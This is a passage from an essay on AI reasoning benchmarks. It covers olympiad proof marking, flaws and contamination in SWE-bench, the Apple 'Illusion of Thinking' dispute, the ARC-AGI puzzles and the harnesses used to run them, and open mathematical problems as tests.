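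*Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by Ivo Petrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tested the quality of models' arguments by asking for full proofs. The team gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, too soon for any of them to have trained on the problems. Each model tried each problem four times, and judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs out of 7. Models that rivalled strong human contestants in competitions that mark only the final answer averaged less than 5% of the marks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team added shortly afterwards, got about 25%.

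In the failed proofs, the models checked a few small cases and claimed the pattern always held, or called the crucial step trivial and skipped it. Their training had rewarded them for putting a final answer in a box, and they did so even on problems that asked for a proof and had no such answer.

Less than four months later, in July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems in ordinary prose. That was the minimum score for a gold medal, a result researchers had placed bets on years before. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs for the company, while the olympiad's own judges marked Google's. Epoch AI notes that the official judges applied the same criteria to AI and human solutions, and considers this a good model for future tests.

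The low marks in March were accurate, and remained so for the models that the public could use. When Petrov's group tested those models on the same July problems, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 points, short of the 19 required for a bronze medal. But the March results didn't justify concluding that language models in general were unable to write proofs. Google said it had given its system a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems, so it too had prepared for the format. Such preparation matters less on a test of proofs, because a contestant who has learned to write proofs that experts accept has learned most of what the test is meant to measure.

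*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of preparation for one format, a neural network trained only to solve Sudoku. It has 800,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than any modern language model. The researchers trained it on 1,000 very hard puzzles, along with versions of them with the digits swapped or the grid rotated or reflected. It then solved 99.999% of 422,786 new puzzles. The network crosses out candidate digits step by step and guesses when it gets stuck, which one could fairly call reasoning about Sudoku. But the team had to train a separate network for mazes, and a Sudoku score alone doesn't distinguish a specialist like this from a system that has learned the game by reading its rules.

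### Marking that rejects correct programs

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real change to an open-source project. The model gets the project's code and a description of a bug, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and threw out the faulty ones.

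OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a programmer who fixed the bug without creating a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical routine, while the tests covered three.

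The auditors had picked tasks that a good model often failed, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved every sound task and failed those 82 would score about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement was not real.

A model can still pass a task with unfair tests if it has memorized the original repair. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which software release introduced the setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark, and all three reproduced parts of it from memory. Given only a task's identification number,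 Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the original repair, including the line numbers. On tasks with unfair tests, models that had seen the solution had an advantage over models that solved only the stated problem.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers put the share at 34.1%. If either figure is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks. This may be partly because some tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

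### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Faulty marking was also central to the most public argument about AI reasoning in 2025. That June, six researchers at Apple published an experiment meant to avoid contamination and to show what happens as problems get harder. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest than on the 2024 one, although people had done better. They suspected that the older questions had leaked into training data. So they turned to four puzzles that they could explain in a prompt and enlarge at will:

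- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding or jumping forward. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
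- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. A program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning versions. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks and began to fail at about 8.

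Two other results seemed more damning. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they were well under their length limit. And when the researchers put a step-by-step solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy hardly improved. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity. Newspapers including *The Guardian* reported the collapse, and many readers took it as proof that such models don't reason at all.

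Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen makes three main objections. First, long answers run into output limits. A move takes about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the 32,767 moves for 15 disks need over 300,000 tokens, but the Apple team allowed 64,000. Some models had cut their lists short with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Second, the Apple team had marked models down for not solving River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, which is the case for six or more pairs with a boat for three. Third, when Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models got it right in under 5,000 tokens.

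The objection about River Crossing was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the sizes with six or more pairs, and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they had a good answer to the objection about output limits. Solving eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 moves. Lawsen himself calculated that models would reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks, well above the sizes at which most of them failed. His programming test is also weak evidence, because he ran few trials and a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory.

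Shojaee and colleagues maintained that River Crossing still supported their case, because models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. A rerun on another model undercut this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, or even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

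The Hanoi failures held up better. Dellibarda Varela's team asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem, but Gemini still failed at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model worked together, they began to struggle at 4 disks and often moved disks back and forth without finishing.

A sudden collapse in accuracy can come from small slips. If a solver gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it will complete 7 disks 88% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time, and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. Each new disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the success rate drops sharply even though the solver is just as accurate on each move. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report sharp collapses on nine puzzles, with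 models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and argue that real reasoning would decline gradually. They overlook the effect of small slips, although their own discussion of the Tower of Hanoi includes the formula that predicts a sharp fall.

Constant, independent slips don't fit the data well either, according to Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They suggest instead that a model gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant parts of a long text, and that these small errors add up until one of them tips the model into a wrong answer. From this they derive a formula for accuracy:

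accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, which is defined by an integral, and γ is the same integral stopped at the second value in the brackets. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for a task of length 50, 63% for length 100 and 22% for length 200.

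Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. In the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the disks at random so that memorized solutions would be useless, and told the model exactly how to choose each move. Accuracy still collapsed, as the Apple team had found, and it followed the predicted curve. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, but worked again when the prompt imposed a single method. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many patterns of results, so their other experiment is more persuasive. They had the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash label every digit in a multiplication with its place, which makes it easier to pick out the right digit. Flash then outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a plain prompt.

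Both teams found that models fail even when given the method, but they drew opposite conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues held that a system that can't follow explicit steps has a basic defect in its reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli held that a task can't reveal a failure of reasoning if there is nothing left to work out. Raju and Netrapalli's view seems better for the Tower of Hanoi, since most people would call someone who lost track after 100 moves without pen and paper careless or tired. But Shojaee's team was right that the models were unreliable over long procedures, and that this didn't show in their scores on mathematics contests.

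### Which weaknesses persist

Later models give rather different results on altered-question tests. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. The four models tested were no longer new, but the stronger ones coped well with rewording, typing errors and odd formatting. Irrelevant sentences still pushed GPT-4o mini below 80% of its normal accuracy, Golsefid's threshold for "collapse", but Gemini 2.5 Flash handled them without trouble. Mirzadeh's team had presented this weakness as a sign of how language models work, but not all of these later models had it.

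All four models failed in two other ways. They went wrong when the prompt contained contradictory instructions, such as an order to disregard the problem, though this may not be a failure of reasoning, since developers train models to obey instructions. They also usually calculated an answer instead of objecting when a problem rested on an impossible premise (say, that 15 eggs broke in a box of 10), which is harder to excuse. They were much better at noticing that a problem lacked necessary information.

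Newer models have odd lapses too. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong, though people also tend to. It also reported that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get one's car cleaned. Epoch AI had the impression that such lapses were getting harder to find. On SimpleBench, a test of similar trick questions, models had risen close to the average human score.

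Models still struggle with long calculations when they have to work without tools. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a puzzle designed to block shortcuts. The model has to discover a hidden rule made of many small clauses. Given the clauses found so far and 32 examples, it has to pick the next clause from 220 possibilities. This requires working out what the known clauses contribute to each example and cancelling that contribution. The rules are random, so the model can't recall the answer, and if it skips the cancelling, the data look random too.

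With 15 known clauses, GPT-5.6 Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Opus 4.8 got 6. With 127, each got 3 out of 100, and with 255 they did no better than guessing. When the researchers let them write and run programs, both models got at least 95% of their completed answers right, even with 255 clauses. Running the code made the difference, at least in smaller models. When the researchers left a working program in view but stopped two smaller models from executing it, accuracy on the next clause fell to almost nothing. So the weakness the Apple team reported in 2025 was still there a year later, but a model with ordinary programming tools can get around it.

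A finding that models haven't memorized a test's questions can also go out of date. The GSM1k study found hardly any sign of memorized questions in the best models of 2024, but OpenAI found in its 2026 audit that every leading model it probed had memorized some programming tasks. The two studies covered different questions and models, so both findings can be right.

Davis and colleagues, who built the small Sudoku network, also gave the same kind of puzzle to general-purpose language models. In April 2026, three leading models solved none of 200. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of 50. The claim that leading language models couldn't solve these puzzles would have been correct in the spring but out of date by the autumn.

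## The ARC puzzles and the attempt to measure learning instead of knowledge

Davis and colleagues trained a Sudoku network to a near-perfect score, but that score gives little idea of how well the network would learn a new game. Chollet (2019), who designed the ARC puzzles, thought the same was true of AI's most celebrated results. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that developers can "buy" any amount of skill at a task they know in advance, either by writing their own knowledge into the system or by giving it more training data.

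Chollet gives the example of a table that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With enough entries, it would play well but be helpless in any other game. A real program, OpenAI Five, practised the game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

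Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn other things. Chollet concluded that no single skill can demonstrate intelligence in a machine, unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system already knew, how much it practised, and how far the tasks differed from the practice. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) describes the idea as a fraction, with the speed of learning on top and the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learner needed underneath. In simplified form, Chollet's formula is

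intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × GD / (P + E) ]

Here w is the value of the skill the system reaches. GD is the generalization difficulty, or how far a good solution has to go beyond what the practice examples show. P is the system's priors, or how much of the solution it had from the start, and E is the relevant experience it took in while practising.

Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with w = 1 and GD = 0.6 (the numbers are invented). One had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/0.3, or 2. The other had priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 2.5, so it scores 0.6/3, or 0.2. An ordinary test would give them the same score, but by this formula the first is ten times as intelligent on this task.

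Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job. No general method can find that length, so nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. The ARC puzzles are a practical substitute, in which Chollet tried to keep priors and experience small for every solver instead of measuring them. The puzzles assume only what some psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples.

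The score, however, is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it measures only skill. It doesn't fall if a system has practised on a million similar puzzles, or if its makers gave it useful tricks. Chollet also didn't assign values for generalization difficulty to individual puzzles. Neither the formula nor the score includes the amount of computation, which the ARC Prize Foundation now reports separately as a cost.

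Chollet presented the definition as useful, not as the only correct one, and tied it to tasks that matter to people. He compared general intelligence to physical fitness, which lets a person learn many sports but not survive on Venus. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

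### Solving a puzzle

The table shows an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones, with two worked examples and a test. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stand for black, blue and red.

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 0 | 2 2 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 0 1 | 2 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 2 2 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
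| 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 2 2 | 1 1 0 0 0 |

The solver first has to group the cells into objects. In the first example, an L-shaped object of three cells turns red and a single cell stays blue. Several rules would explain this. The rule could be to turn the leftmost object red, or the highest, or the largest, or any object with more than one cell.

In the second example, the leftmost and highest object is a bar of two cells, and it stays blue. That eliminates every rule on the list except "the largest object turns red". In the test, the T-shaped object has four cells and the bar has two, so the answer is 0 0 2 2 2 in the top row, 0 0 0 2 0 in the middle and 1 1 0 0 0 at the bottom.

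A system can't look this answer up, because each puzzle has a different rule. But a system that has practised on thousands of puzzles about object sizes would probably think of this rule sooner, and so need less ability to adapt.

### The first version and o3

Chollet published the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. The puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. When Solim LeGris and colleagues later tested more than 1,700 people on the 800 public puzzles, the average person solved about 76% of the easier half and 64% of the harder half.

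In the first contest, in 2020, 913 teams competed and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The winning program tried combinations of grid operations written by its makers until one fitted the examples. In Chollet's terms, much of its skill came from the priors they had given it. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a program trains briefly on a new puzzle's own examples before it answers.

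In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The estimate Mitchell cited, of close to $5,000 per puzzle, was for this model. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which Chollet had published for that purpose.

The foundation considers o3's result a real change in what AI could do. Language models had grown enormously since 2019 and been trained on more text, but without extended reasoning they still did poorly on the puzzles, even in March 2026. That is a good argument that extended reasoning helped, though it doesn't show how much of o3's result came from training on similar puzzles.

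### From 3% to 95.8%

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires the solver to combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or work out what a symbol means within a puzzle. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about 300 seconds on average. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that people can solve all of them without training.

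In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* reported that OpenAI's public release of o3, which differed from the version tested in December, scored 3%. That autumn, a team from NVIDIA won the contest with 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The team had trained a small model on artificial puzzles and added test-time training.

By December, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles for less than $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its own prompts and code. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

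The foundation suspects that practice explains some of this rise. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this millions of times. Keeping the test puzzles hidden doesn't stop such practice from helping if they resemble the public ones. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the standard ARC colours for these numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

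This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but weak evidence that it had memorized any hidden answers. It could have learned the colours from public discussion of the puzzles. By Chollet's formula, a high score after training on a million practice puzzles is less impressive than the same score after training on none. Outsiders can't adjust scores for this because companies don't publish how much they trained their models on such puzzles.

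A few independent researchers have tried to limit the practice. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that started untrained and learned only from about a thousand ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde thinks ARC-AGI-1 is still not saturated as a test of learning from little data.

Case and Danger used no neural networks in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. It needed hardly any practice, but it had larger priors because they gave it detectors for useful patterns.

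### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced still grids with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

They also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Random play had to win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed it to win more often on the introductory level.

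The foundation recruited 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. In a five-level game, the levels are weighted from 1 for the first to 5 for the last. A system that matches the human baseline on the first four levels but can't finish the last scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. If it finishes the last level with twice as many actions as the baseline, it receives a quarter of that level's weight and its total rises to 75%.

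Counting actions brought part of Chollet's E into the score for the first time, because a player gains experience of a game by making moves. The score still excludes practice before the test and thinking between moves. GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $20 per game, including the bonus for solving it.

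*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that comparing an AI's efficiency with people's does not show what ability underlies its performance. Two players can use the same number of moves but understand the game quite differently.

The table compares the three versions. Its early scores come from different kinds of system, so they show only roughly where each test began.

| Version | Typical time for people | Early machine score | Best score by November 2026 |
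|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 30 seconds per puzzle | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | about 5 minutes per puzzle | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | about 8 minutes per solved game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% with a provider adapter |

### What the harness lets a model remember

At first the foundation wanted no harness beyond a minimal program that passed moves and boards back and forth, because it had seen how much a clever harness could raise scores. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the insight the designers had built into the harness helped in some games but not in others.

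The minimal setup was also flawed because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest parts of the record of moves and brief notes once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI compared this with its own setup, which kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. With OpenAI's setup, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

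Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that developers had made for the benchmark, but allowed general settings that every customer could use, if testers reported them and the cost. By September the foundation was publishing results from both the standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and the "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning. The adapter also condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

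Scores on the foundation's hidden games differ greatly between the two:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard figures for the last three models come from Faisal. Fable 5.2's second figure comes from the foundation's results page, which doesn't list the harness, but the figure is too high to be the standard one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable on the standard harness, rather than 81.2%. Either figure puts Fable ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that harness, but Astra leads with the adapter.

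Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Constantin also objects to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large rise in eight weeks.

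The headline overstates the result, though. Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, even with its reasoning preserved in much the same way. Memory helped both models, but only Astra could do nearly everything with it.

The standard score is better for comparing models with one another, though it partly reflects how well they write notes for themselves. The adapter score is fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. Neither score measures how much the model practised on similar games beforehand.

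Chollet's rule against custom-made harnesses excludes some striking results. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The team reran games with poor scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which inflates the total. The public games are also a weak test because anyone can study them in advance. To show this, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human games.

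The idea behind the harness was still good. In September, ARC Prize reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. The foundation had predicted in the spring that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning had earlier. Astra no longer needed an outside team to supply the idea, though nobody has shown that OpenAI took it from one.

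### The offline winners of 2026

The foundation's annual contest avoids some of these problems. Entries run without internet access on limited hardware, so teams can't use commercial models and the hidden tasks stay with the organizers. The foundation announced the latest results on 4 December 2026, and Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for the grand prize. Nobody had reached it in 2024 or 2025. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier.

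Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and Chen came second. The $700,000 grand prize for that track remains unclaimed. The two tracks drew 8,466 teams, and the winners have to publish their code.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one leading entry works. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of an openly available language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the system tries short runs of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. These files remain when the model's working memory fills up, so they serve some of the same purpose as the provider adapter.

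Frieder's system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards, which use different tasks from the final ranking. It needed a 176-billion-parameter model, heavily compressed to fit the hardware, and some entries used extra training on the system's earlier runs. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the scores.

Such a result is good evidence against leaked answers, because the organizers kept the final tasks private. It is weaker evidence of learning in Chollet's sense, because the system's builders knew what kind of test it would face and many of their design choices added to its priors. By contrast, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score, though on different puzzles.

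### What Chollet, the foundation and Marcus concluded

In the spring of 2026, the foundation had said that to beat ARC-AGI-3, a system must match people's action efficiency, on average, on hidden games it was seeing for the first time. GPT-6 Astra met that standard in September with the adapter. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with the words in its title. The foundation, however, refused to call the model AGI.

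Its refusal was consistent with what it had said before AI passed the test. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 55 puzzle games cover very few of those skills. Chollet could still bring forward his forecast for AGI, because the result can be evidence that AGI is closer without showing that it has been achieved.

Marcus was impressed by Astra but objected to inferring general intelligence from one feat, and he and Chollet largely agree on this. Chollet's formula ties intelligence to a range of tasks, so success on one kind of game can't establish intelligence over a wider range.

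Marcus's question about robustness is harder to settle with existing results. The drop from 99.9% to 62.7% mainly shows how much the games depend on memory, rather than that the ability is fragile, since a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play worse. Games from an unrelated designer, with different controls and visuals, would be a better test of robustness.

Marcus was pleased that Astra used explicit models of the games, which supports his long-held view that such models are useful. But Astra also shows that a system built around a language model can produce them, so it gives less support to anyone who thought language models would have to be replaced first.

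### Did each version fix a flaw?

ARC-AGI-2 corrected a known weakness of the original test, which was that brute-force search could apparently solve about half the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues had found that the entries to the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, although the best entry alone solved about 20%. The new puzzles were harder to solve by brute force, and the foundation tried all of them on people first.

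But it kept the old format and published about ten puzzles for every hidden one, so developers could keep generating practice material that resembled the test. The puzzles also took people ten times as long to solve, so scores fell partly because the questions were harder.

ARC-AGI-3 addressed the problem of practice more directly. The foundation kept most of the games hidden and designed them to differ from the public ones. Using games also let the foundation test exploration, which is impossible with still grids. These changes improved the test in addition to lowering scores.

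A grid puzzle fits into a single prompt, but a game in the new format can last for hundreds of moves, so the way the harness handled memory had a large effect on scores. Some of the test's early difficulty was therefore artificial, though GPT-5.6 Sol still fell far short of full marks with better memory settings.

AI then beat ARC-AGI-3 within six months. Astra may be that good at learning new games. OpenAI may also have trained it on large numbers of artificial games of the same type, which the foundation counts as overfitting and wants to exclude from its official results. The foundation can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it can't tell how much each explanation contributed. Chollet included experience in his formula seven years ago, but nobody outside the companies can measure it yet.

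The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organizers call the "invention gap" by setting tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. This would test a further ability, not fix a flaw in the games. It will also be harder to mark, because nobody can write an answer key for an idea that no one has had yet. An ARC puzzle has one correct grid, which its designer knew from the start.

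## Unsolved mathematical problems as tests

A mathematician can set an AI system a problem without knowing the answer, because experts or a computer program can check each step of any proof it produces.

An open problem also rules out two common explanations for a good result. Nobody has published a solution, so a model can't have memorized one. The problem isn't easy either, because people have tried and failed to solve it, in some cases for more than a century. A system that can't reason would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a famous conjecture, so such a proof would be very strong evidence that the system can reason.

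Sometimes, though, a problem is listed as open only because whoever keeps the list hasn't come across the solution. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that of 32 AI solutions tracked by the mathematician Terence Tao, 14 were already in earlier papers. In 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the answers were already in print. Other problems may be open because hardly anyone has tried them.

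### What an announced proof leaves out

Even when an AI system produces a valid proof of a new result, there is a lot outsiders usually can't find out about the system. Adamczewski and Bloom list these gaps in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Companies announce solutions but not failed attempts, and they often don't disclose how much computing they used or how far a mathematician steered the model. It can be hard to tell how much of the argument was already in the literature. Because each company picks its own problems, nobody can compare the models.

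Unreported failures weaken the evidence from a solved open problem less than they weaken a multiple-choice score. A model that guesses often enough will eventually pick the right letter, but it won't produce a long valid proof by guessing. The failures still matter for predicting how the model will do on other problems. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 400 open problems would produce about four celebrated results, yet it would fail on nearly every such problem a mathematician brought to it.

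Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark to close most of these gaps. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then open on his website for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model works without human guidance and can spend at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Writing in Lean makes the task harder, and the selection left out every problem that AI had solved before August 2026. Even so, these scores are low for a year when AI was solving far more famous problems.

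A proof also doesn't show whether a model's mathematical ability carries over to other kinds of work. In mathematics, a model can use a proof checker to find out whether each attempt is correct, but most jobs have no comparable check.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems and First Proof

FrontierMath: Open Problems began in early 2026 with 15 questions that, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement, professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. Each comes with its own verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that some verifiers are very simple, such as one that checks whether certain whole numbers solve an equation. Others provide strong evidence instead of proof. For example, if a model factors very large numbers within a tight time limit, it has probably found a major new method, but a few successes don't prove that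 the method always works.

This way of marking restricts the choice of problems, because a program can check a number or a construction much more easily than an argument in words. According to the blog post *Moderately Interesting*, the mathematicians who contributed the 15 problems rated four as "moderately interesting", five as solid results, three as major advances and three as breakthroughs.

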